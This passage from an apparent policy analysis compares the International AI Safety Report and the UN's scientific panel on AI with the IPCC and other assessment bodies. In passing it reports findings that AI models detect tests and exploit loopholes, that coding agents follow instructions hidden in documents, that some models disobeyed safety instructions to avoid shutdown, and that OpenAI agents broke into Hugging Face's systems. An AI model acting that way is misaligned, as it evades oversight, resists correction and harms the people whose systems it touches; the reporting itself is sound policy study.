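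The second group was 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The third came from companies and civil society organisations. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the 18 is a Chinese developer, although the Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the previous edition.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections before these groups saw the combined text. The writers then considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate". The 2026 edition describes this process without mentioning review editors or a published record of comments and replies, both of which the IPCC has. Readers therefore have no obvious way to find out what changes OpenAI requested.

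The review was also less external than it looks from the long list of reviewers. At least five of the 30 civil society organisations listed, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of the report's writers. A different employee may have reviewed the draft, but an organisation is not fully independent when it reviews a text that its own employee helped to write.

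### What "full discretion" means

According to Bengio and colleagues, the independent writers "jointly had full discretion" over the report's content. A government can nominate an adviser, who can criticise the draft, but the writers decide how to respond. The 2026 edition describes the advisory panel's role as "technical feedback only". The Saudi nominee can argue for a change but cannot delay a sentence, as a Saudi delegate to the IPCC can.

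In 2024, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the interim report's tone was excessively negative. The report acknowledged that people could still shape the future of AI, but he worried that its language made the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever they did, and that policymakers would therefore take it less seriously. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio and the secretariat had sought consensus among the panel members and offered anyone who still disagreed the chance to record their objections. They printed Seoighe's on a page headed "Differing views", which named no other member.

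Neither later edition lists such a page in its table of contents. Perhaps no nominee asked for one, but readers can't tell whether the nominees agreed or had no place to disagree in public.

The experts do not formally endorse the text either. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, of any individual writer or adviser, or even of Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. By contrast, each of the ten members of the 1964 committee had to approve its entire report. The only belief that Bengio and colleagues attribute to all contributors to the AI report is that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

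This makes it easier to recruit people who disagree. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. Hinton has warned that it could wipe out humanity. They could hardly have agreed on how dangerous AI is, but they could all help describe the evidence. But a minister who quotes a finding cannot claim that a hundred experts, or 29 governments, have agreed to it.

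Ministers can still express their views in the forewords. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data. The report itself does not take policy positions like these. India was about to host the next AI summit, and the foreword let it present its priorities without changing the scientific text.

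### How the findings changed

The summaries of the AI Safety Report use the word "likely" without the percentages that the IPCC attaches to it, as in the 2026 finding that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Where experts disagree, the writers usually describe the opposing views. In the interim report, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. This approach is honest, but readers cannot learn from it how many experts hold each view or which group has the better evidence.

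The 2026 edition is somewhat more specific about the future. It uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also uses forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Like the IPCC's storylines, the scenarios let people describe the same set of possibilities even if they disagree about how likely each one is.

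The International AI Safety Report said in January 2025 that AI systems had shown "some ability" to give instructions for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. In earlier tests, plans made with such systems were not significantly better than plans people made with the internet alone. OpenAI then tested its o1 model, and evaluators rated the model's plans better than those of experts with PhDs 72 percent of the time. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

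The 2025 edition also cautioned that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and that nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with an AI system's help. The summary added that real attempts to develop such weapons still required "substantial additional resources and expertise".

The 2026 summary puts less weight on these obstacles. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could now provide expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers had released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The summary no longer states that such work requires substantial resources. It states only that it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

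The finding became more worrying between the two editions, but it is hard to say by how much. A company that "could not rule out" a danger may have built a dangerous model, run poor tests, or become more cautious. The summary gives no probability to help readers choose between these explanations.

Both editions define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 summary called such scenarios "hypothetical" and reported a "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It also reported that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

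The 2026 summary still concludes that current systems lack the capabilities, but it no longer calls the scenarios hypothetical or describes the three views. Instead, it cites new evidence that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability might go undetected before release.

That evidence weakens the reassuring half of the finding. Tests are one of the main ways to learn what a system can do, so if models behave differently when tested, a conclusion that they lack some capability is less secure than it was a year earlier. The summary states the conclusion and the problem in consecutive sentences but does not say how much the problem should reduce confidence in the conclusion. The IPCC has confidence terms for this purpose. An IPCC author might have written that current systems lack the capabilities "with medium confidence",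 and readers could then have seen whether the confidence fell in the next edition.

### The American refusal

Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, and the same countries except the United States nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The American government declined to back the new edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. China nominated an adviser for both editions.

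The earlier American support had come from the Biden administration. Saif Khan, an official at the US Department of Commerce, was the American nominee by May 2024. Donald Trump had been in office for nine days when the first full report appeared in January 2025. The next month, his administration refused to sign the closing declaration of the AI summit in Paris. In January 2026, four weeks before the second full report, Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations. The refusal to back the AI Safety Report fits this pattern, so it is weak evidence that American officials had found any particular fault with the text.

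The American refusal seems to have had little effect on who contributed. Nine of the writers work at American universities, and the largest American AI developers reviewed the draft. No government approves the report, so the United States could not have blocked it from within, and its departure did not stop it. But most leading AI companies are American, and Washington has more power over them than any other government does. The refusal means that the government best placed to act on the findings has no association with them.

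The writers' full discretion over the AI Safety Report may have made it easier to refuse to back it. A government that declines to back the report loses only the right to comment, while one that leaves the IPCC loses its power over the wording.

### Use by governments

Governments have publicised the report more visibly than they have used it. It was on the programme of the AI summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Australia's industry department introduces Bengio and colleagues' report on a web page that names the Australian adviser and the four Australian organisations that reviewed it. Kenya had a launch event at Daystar University, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. This suggests that people in several countries consider the report worth reading, but it does not show that any government made a different decision because of it.

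The report has had a clearer influence on research planning. In 2025, researchers from several countries met in Singapore, with its government's support, to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they based their list on the first full report. This influence is more limited than that of the IPCC's 1.5°C report, which Britain used to reconsider its national emissions target. The AI Safety Report is only a few years old, and its influence on officials may not appear in public documents. But there is also no treaty like the Montreal Protocol that requires governments to consult it by a given date.

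Some readers also take its descriptions for advice. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but its 2026 summary describes using several safeguards at once as "more robust". The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation that reports on UN negotiations, wrote that the report "recommends" this. The Standard likewise wrote that the report "proposes" finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. The writers did not tell governments to require either measure, but readers can easily take a statement that one approach works better than another as a recommendation.

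### Criticisms and replies

The report's most obvious weakness is that it depends on one chair and one government. Bengio has led every edition and is ultimately responsible for the text. He is also one of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to develop safer AI systems. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN AI panel, he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew, Xinhua reported. A sceptical reader may suspect that his views shape the report. About a quarter of the writers he chose for the 2026 edition work for groups that specialise in the risks or governance of advanced AI.

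Bengio can reply that people who study AI risks are the obvious choice to write about them, as climate scientists are for the IPCC. He also recruited Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the most prominent critics of predictions of catastrophe. The 2026 report is more restrained than many of his public warnings, since it states that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control. But he still chooses the writers, and no body like the IPCC's elected Bureau checks his choices.

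Britain's role raises a similar concern. The UK government published the first full report in its own research series. Nine of the 14 members of the secretariat for the 2026 edition work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In 1963 the US Public Health Service tried to use its position as employer of the smoking committee's staff to hurry the committee's members. Bengio replies that Britain agreed at the start to give the scientists complete independence, and he thanked it for this in both the interim report and the first full report. There is no public sign that the government has broken this promise.

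One change in the report's scope shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the British government influenced it. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The next full edition of the AI Safety Report had no section on bias. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN AI panel, which covers broader social effects. His explanation is plausible, and the edition also dropped topics that the British announcement had not mentioned, such as copyright. But a report hosted by several governments would not have raised the suspicion of British influence.

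Critics have also objected to the report's scope. It covers general-purpose AI and mentions specialised systems, such as facial recognition software, only as background. It does not try to weigh the benefits of AI against the risks. The engineer Roel Dobbe made a different complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full report. He found much of the report informative, but objected that it dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe works on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. He distinguished safety from reliability, which means that a system consistently does what its designers intended. A medical chatbot, for instance, could answer questions as designed and still contribute to a death if a hospital used it in place of night nurses.

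The 2026 edition partly answers this criticism. The chapter on solutions, called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025, is now called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional problems and on how societies can withstand and recover from AI-related harm. Dobbe himself was an informal reviewer. But the edition covers fewer social risks than the one before, although Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more on education, democracy and human rights. The team's reply is that a careful assessment is most useful at the frontier of AI, because evidence is scarcest there, and that a UN panel now covers the rest. This is reasonable as long as the UN panel covers the rest well.

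The last objection concerns the quality of the evidence. Many of the sources are preprints, papers released before journal review, and many others come from AI companies. The writers mark company sources with an asterisk in the references. In the 2025 section on biological risks, the 72 percent figure and most of the other striking results come from one company source, OpenAI's own account of its tests of o1. For two of those results, on simulated mass production and delivery, the writers warned that OpenAI had not published enough detail to show how well its tests reflected the practical difficulties.

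The 2022 ozone assessment could cite only papers that a journal had accepted, so it could not have used unreviewed evidence from companies. The same rule would have excluded nearly everything known about the newest AI models from the International AI Safety Report, because a journal can take longer to review a paper than a company takes to replace the model. Companies also have access to their models before release and records of how people misuse them, which outsiders usually lack. The report's team therefore has good reason to use company evidence, and it has been open about the limits of that evidence.

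A company decides which tests to run on its models and which results to publish, and it may gain from making a model look safe or powerful. The US Surgeon General's 1964 committee on smoking could set aside the tobacco companies' material because other researchers had already followed hundreds of thousands of smokers. The International AI Safety Report often lacks such independent evidence. Its 2026 edition reported that several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, and this finding relied on the developers' own tests and their own decisions about how much risk was too much.

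## The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary advisory body to study how countries could cooperate in governing AI. The body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments in its final report the next year, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Governments agreed to create both in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology, but took another eleven months to settle the details.

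One dispute was over how much control governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed anything that governments could use to influence the panel's work.

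A draft from May 2025 contained a possible compromise. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members. Governments would have nominated and elected half of it, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. Outside the negotiations, Morse and colleagues proposed a council that could approve the panel's annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. The final text provides for neither the committee nor the council.

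The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, requires the panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an institution, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

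Each year the panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on existing research. Its members may also issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

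The resolution does not explain how members should review drafts, settle disagreements or handle disclosed conflicts of interest. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, arguing that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed rules. The IPCC's member governments set its procedures, whereas the UN panel's members had to devise their own while writing their first report.

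The exclusion of military AI is hard to apply, because the same model can find software flaws for a criminal, a company's security team or an army. The panel may assess the first two uses but not the third. Its members have taken the limit to exclude chemical and biological misuse too, where it concerns the military.

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Governments could nominate candidates, but Guterres only had to give their nominations "due consideration". The UN's telecommunications agency, its education and science agency UNESCO, and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 21 men and 19 women.

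The 40 members hold 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members come from African countries. Most members are AI specialists, but the panel also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media.

Governments had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

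Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," she said, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also quoted her as saying "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

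The United States could have forced a vote on the panel six months earlier, when the General Assembly created it, but let the resolution pass without one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, on the same day, American delegates demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. In February Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the choice of members was part of the problem, but her argument about the UN's competence would apply to any members.

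The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not reject individual nominees. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, and its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. He alleged that the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. In 1962, organisations could veto nominees to the smoking committee, but giving all 193 governments that power might have left few names on the list.

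Britain's representative voted for the list but asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion. He also urged them to publish these procedures.

### How the members wrote the preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Their annual report was due in July, about four months later. The 1964 committee had taken 14 months to report on one subject. The UN panel instead produced a preliminary report, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

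Three employees of the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, partly because UN bodies compete for control of AI policy. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, still coordinates the secretariat.

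The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. The members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. These safeguards are useful, but two passages in the report favour UN projects. The members called a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option" and suggested that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. They may simply think these are good ideas, but because UN staff helped draft the text, a sceptical government could suspect that the staff influenced these passages.

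The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for the panel's work or supported it in kind. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not disclosed the amounts, any conditions attached, or the members' individual interests. They stressed that the lack of disclosure was not evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to having one.

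The members' interests matter because four of the 40 hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommended that the UN panel publish its members' declarations and create a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

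The panel requires much less agreement than the 1964 committee, which required unanimity. Its report represents a "broad consensus", but "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document". Elsewhere the members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". This rule allowed 40 people to finish quickly, and it may have preserved findings that one member would have blocked. But as a result, readers cannot tell which findings every member supported. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over the disagreements it was supposed to document.

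The members' account of their work mentions no external review. They call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which was to follow publication. Specialists reading the relevant sections could have caught two mistakes, though neither undermines a main finding. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60 percent, makes the comparison with 1940, and limits it to the United States. The members also supported a claim that well-designed AI tools had improved learning by citing a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to children.

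Gill nevertheless told the press that the realities described in the report were "independently verified". The panel's members are independent experts, but their job was to summarise other people's research, and they did not describe any outside check of their summary.

### Findings

The panel warns chiefly that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel also cited research that ranks software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of the tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

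They cautioned that such scores can mislead, because a model may have memorised the answers from its training data. Like the AI Safety Report, they warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and that governments depend largely on the companies' own safety results. Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel had relied on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrected for the problem. This criticism is fairest when applied to the account of cyberattacks, which draws heavily on Anthropic's description of its Mythos model. It is less fair to the measurements of task length, which come from METR, a non-profit that tests models but does not sell them.

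Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The United States also had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The panel concluded that poorer countries need their own expertise and infrastructure, not just access to AI. Without these, they depend on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt.

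The benefits also depend on how people use AI. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because clinics were already in place to treat them. In an experiment in Türkiye, researchers randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 percent better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did poorly on a later test, so they had probably learned less than their practice scores suggested. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

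AI is also less reliable in some languages. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel found that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless people have adapted and tested it for that language.

The members paid particular attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. Attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. In laboratory tests, some models tried to avoid being shut down by disobeying safety instructions. The members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions. That is true, but scientists can't guarantee the safety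 of many complex technologies, and a government can't tell from the statement how likely serious harm is.

Several findings concern people who already use AI or are harmed by its misuse. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In experiments, additional training made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and its false claims were as persuasive as its true ones. Chatbots that flatter their users have encouraged paranoid and suicidal thinking in some vulnerable people.

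The panel did not always follow its rule against recommending policy. Its members wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate how systems persuade people, not just what they produce. The IPCC has the same rule, so its reports may not tell governments to introduce a measure. A government that opposes regulation could use such sentences to dismiss the rest of the panel's report as advocacy.

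### Questions the panel could not answer

The report ends with seven examples of subjects on which the members could not draw confident conclusions.

| Subject | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity | Whether savings on individual tasks add up to growth across an economy |
| Jobs | The overall effect on employment, and whether new jobs will be good and widely available |
| Chemical and biological attacks | How much AI increases the danger from people outside governments |
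| Environment | The full use of energy, water and minerals, because reporting has no common standard |
| Supply chain | The combined effects of mining, chip-making, data work and disposal |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work in practice |
| Individuals and society | How people's use of AI adds up to changes in trust, culture and civic life |

AI's effect on productivity is very uncertain. In one forecast that the panel cites, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in another it raises economic output by 5 to 7 percent. In a scenario where AI automates all work, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

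The members were more confident about jobs in one chapter than in this list. They reported that employment had fallen by roughly 15 percent, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while a Danish study had found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They called this evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the American figure covers only a narrow age group.

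The UN panel's list of seven subjects does not include loss of control, although the 2025 AI Safety Report recorded sharp disagreement among experts about it. The panel offered the list only as examples, so its members may well consider this question open too. But a government would have learned more from a description of that disagreement than from the observation that science offers no guarantees.

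### The Geneva Dialogue and the next reports

Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, in what the Holy See (2026) called the first such exchange with the co-chairs. The report came out on 1 July, which left governments only five days to study it before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel's website offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, even though the report is about the neglect of other languages.

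Governments had commissioned the report for the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The UN scheduled the Dialogue alongside an existing AI conference run by its telecommunications agency, and more than 30 panel members planned to attend. Under the resolution, ministers, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in the same meeting. The Dialogue's co-chairs, who came from El Salvador and Estonia for the first session, write a summary of the discussion. The Dialogue cannot regulate AI or order anyone to act on the panel's findings.

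In June, the members planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance works, and possibly on courts, financial markets, space and quantum technology. Their first brief instead covered the Hugging Face attack, which the plan could not have included because it happened after the preliminary report came out. This was a sensible use of their power to choose their own subjects.

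The 2027 report could have a more direct use. The second Dialogue will discuss it in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may use that review to decide whether the panel continues, although the current members' terms run until February 2029.

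### Breadth and balance

The panel's mandate covers nearly every civilian use of AI, and the members tried to summarise the subject in fewer than 40 pages. They could give biological attacks only a few sentences. They said they had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but did not explain how they had chosen them.

Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered inequality and everyday harms in much less depth. They noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Their description fits the panel's publicity better than its report. In the press release, Bengio warned of catastrophic harm and Ressa of risks "to our species", but the report has long passages on children, languages, privacy and work. The report does omit any explanation of how the members ranked these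 subjects, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who was on the panel.

In the panel's defence, governments asked for a report on opportunities, risks and impacts, so its members could not have covered only a few dangers. They can return to a subject in more depth in thematic briefs. A narrow report might also have interested fewer governments, because China and the developing countries had asked for their needs to be addressed as well as the risks of the most advanced systems.

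The panel can have no more than two members of any nationality. Americans make up 5 percent of it, although American institutions produced more than half of the notable models in 2025. A panel chosen only for knowledge of frontier AI would probably have had many more Americans. But nationality is a poor guide to where people work, as the IPCC's author lists show, and members from other countries may have spent years at American universities or companies.

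The wider membership also brought useful knowledge. Anna Korhonen of Finland had co-written the study behind the panel's finding that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI but remain neglected. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates had helped test ways to improve AI in African languages. Like IPCC authors, they were assessing evidence that included their own work, which is another reason to have outside reviewers.

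More American members would not necessarily have given the panel a better view of frontier AI. The main thing outside experts lack is access to AI companies' unreleased models and unpublished test results, and a professor in California may have no more access than one in Kampala.

### Two reports with one leader

Bengio led the AI Safety Report for more than two years before he became co-chair of the UN panel. The AI Safety Report and the panel's report both cover what advanced AI can do, how criminals might misuse it, and whether people could lose control of it.

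The UN says its panel fills a gap left by other bodies because it is global, represents many regions and disciplines, and reports regularly rather than once. Regular reporting does not distinguish it from the AI Safety Report, which has appeared in several editions since 2024. Its scope distinguishes it better, since the UN panel also considers benefits, languages, jobs and human rights. Only the UN panel has a formal duty to present its findings to a meeting of all governments.

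Bengio chooses who writes the AI Safety Report, but not who writes the UN panel's reports. The panel's other members elected him to share the chair with Ressa, and he had no formal role in selecting those members. His influence on the panel is therefore easier to check. His presence on both bodies may also prevent them from accidentally publishing contradictory findings.

However, agreement between the two reports only weakly confirms either one. The UN panel's members cited the 2026 AI Safety Report at least seven times, on points including the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance. They listed it twice in their references, as if it were two sources. A minister who sees the same warning in both reports might think two groups had reached it separately, when one had partly relied on the other. The members could reduce this risk by citing the original studies wherever possible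 and stating where they disagree with the earlier report.

### American opposition

The panel cannot set rules, inspect a company or require a government to adopt its conclusions, so the American charge that the UN wants to "dictate" AI governance does not match the panel's powers. The charge applies slightly better to the Dialogue, whose co-chairs will look for common positions on governance, but those positions would not bind the United States either.

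Lovelace's concern about authoritarian influence is also hard to support from the preliminary report. The panel includes two Chinese members and a Russian, yet its members warned that AI lets governments monitor whole populations and could help authoritarian rulers take control. They also cited a study of 37 countries which found that language models rated countries more favourably if their governments controlled the media more tightly. Her complaint about the selection is stronger, because the UN has published the general criteria but has not explained how it reduced 2,600 applicants to 40.

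Most American allies voted for the panel, and two Americans serve on it, so the US refusal did not isolate its members from American science. It may still limit what they can learn and how much effect their findings have, because Washington has power over American developers. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If American officials required companies to share test results with outside scientists, the panel could assess evidence it now has to take largely on trust.

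The United States can oppose the panel again when the General Assembly reviews it, but the February vote suggests that the US would struggle to persuade a majority to end the panel's work. The panel also needs enough governments and foundations to keep funding it, because the resolution provides no new UN budget and relies on existing resources and voluntary contributions.

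## Which parts of the model carry over to AI

Of the five bodies compared here, only the IPCC needs governments to approve its text.

| Body | Commission | Members | Rule for findings | Review | Government sign-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 committee | US Surgeon General, after four health charities asked for an inquiry | Ten, with no public position on smoking; outside organisations could veto names | Unanimity, with no minority report | Consultants advised early; outsiders did not see the final text | None |
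| Ozone assessments | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, through WMO and UNEP | Scientists choose the authors; governments suggest names | Scientists agree on the conclusions at a meeting | Outside scientists comment on successive drafts | None |
| IPCC | Member governments | An elected Bureau chooses authors from nominees | Authors agree on a text and rate their confidence in fixed terms | Open to experts, then governments; comments and replies published | Line by line for the summary |
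| AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, led by the UK | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | Writers decide, and describe opposing views | Advisers, companies and civil society groups; no published replies | None |
| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | Forty, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point | Members described no external review of their first report | None |

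People who call for an "IPCC for AI" may want a regular report that governments take seriously, or they may want governments to approve the wording. The ozone assessments show that governments can take a report seriously without approving its wording. The UN panel could also copy other parts of the IPCC model without much trouble, such as sending drafts to outside specialists and publishing their comments with the replies. This kind of review takes staff, money and time, but it would work for almost any subject.

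The harder problems come from AI itself. The technology changes within months, companies hold much of the evidence, the most serious warnings concern systems that nobody has built, and experts start from different assumptions.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

If a measured capability doubles every D months, a report whose evidence is L months old understates it by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L/D is the number of doublings in that time. With a doubling time of four months, a report based on year-old evidence is three doublings behind, so it understates the capability by a factor of 8.

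The estimates of D come from METR's measurements of task length. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarised these as showing that task length doubles every four to seven months. A chart in the panel's preliminary report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024.

| Age of the evidence | Factor if D = 4 months | Factor if D = 7 months |
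| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 116 |

Suppose a panel finds that the best AI system can complete tasks that take an expert one hour. A year later, the best system could complete tasks of roughly three to eight hours. After four years, the range would be 116 hours (about three weeks of full-time work) to 4,096 hours (about two years). The four-year interval in the ozone treaty would therefore be far too long for a report on what AI systems can do, although the range is too wide to be a useful forecast and the trend may not last four years.

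The calculation has other limits. METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, and AI may improve at a different rate in nursing or diplomacy. The factor also measures how outdated a report has become, not how much more dangerous AI is. A system that can complete tasks eight times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might have just become able to do something harmful that earlier systems could not. And many findings age slowly. For example, if a panel reports that most of the computing power for AI is in the United States, that will probably still be true a year later.

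Even a yearly report is somewhat out of date when it appears. The 2026 AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out two months later. If the next edition appears a year after that, readers will by then be relying on evidence 14 months old, which gives a factor of 4 to 11. Authors can help by saying which way a result is likely to be wrong. The UN panel reported that AI agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because systems had improved since the tests.

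An important event can also happen just after a report comes out. The UN panel released its report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR published its investigation on 26 August, and the panel followed with a brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended.

The panel's July report had warned that agents might violate their instructions and that groups of agents could collude. A minister who read it after the attack would have learned that such an event was possible, but not how this one had happened. The panel could hardly have done much better, because working out how an attack happened is a job for an investigator with access to the technical records. An assessment panel is more useful later, when it can compare several incidents. Without the power to issue briefs, though,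 this panel would have had to wait for its next annual report to publish such a comparison.

According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, some industry insiders predict human-level AI within three years. If they are right, an assessment on the IPCC's cycle could begin before such systems exist and end after they arrive. The article therefore supports Pouget and colleagues' recommendation to pair a slow UN process with a faster scientific one.

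### Evidence that companies hold

Outsiders can examine an AI model before its release only if the developer lets them, and after release they usually depend on the developer to find out how people use it. By contrast, researchers could count deaths among smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and atmospheric scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's.

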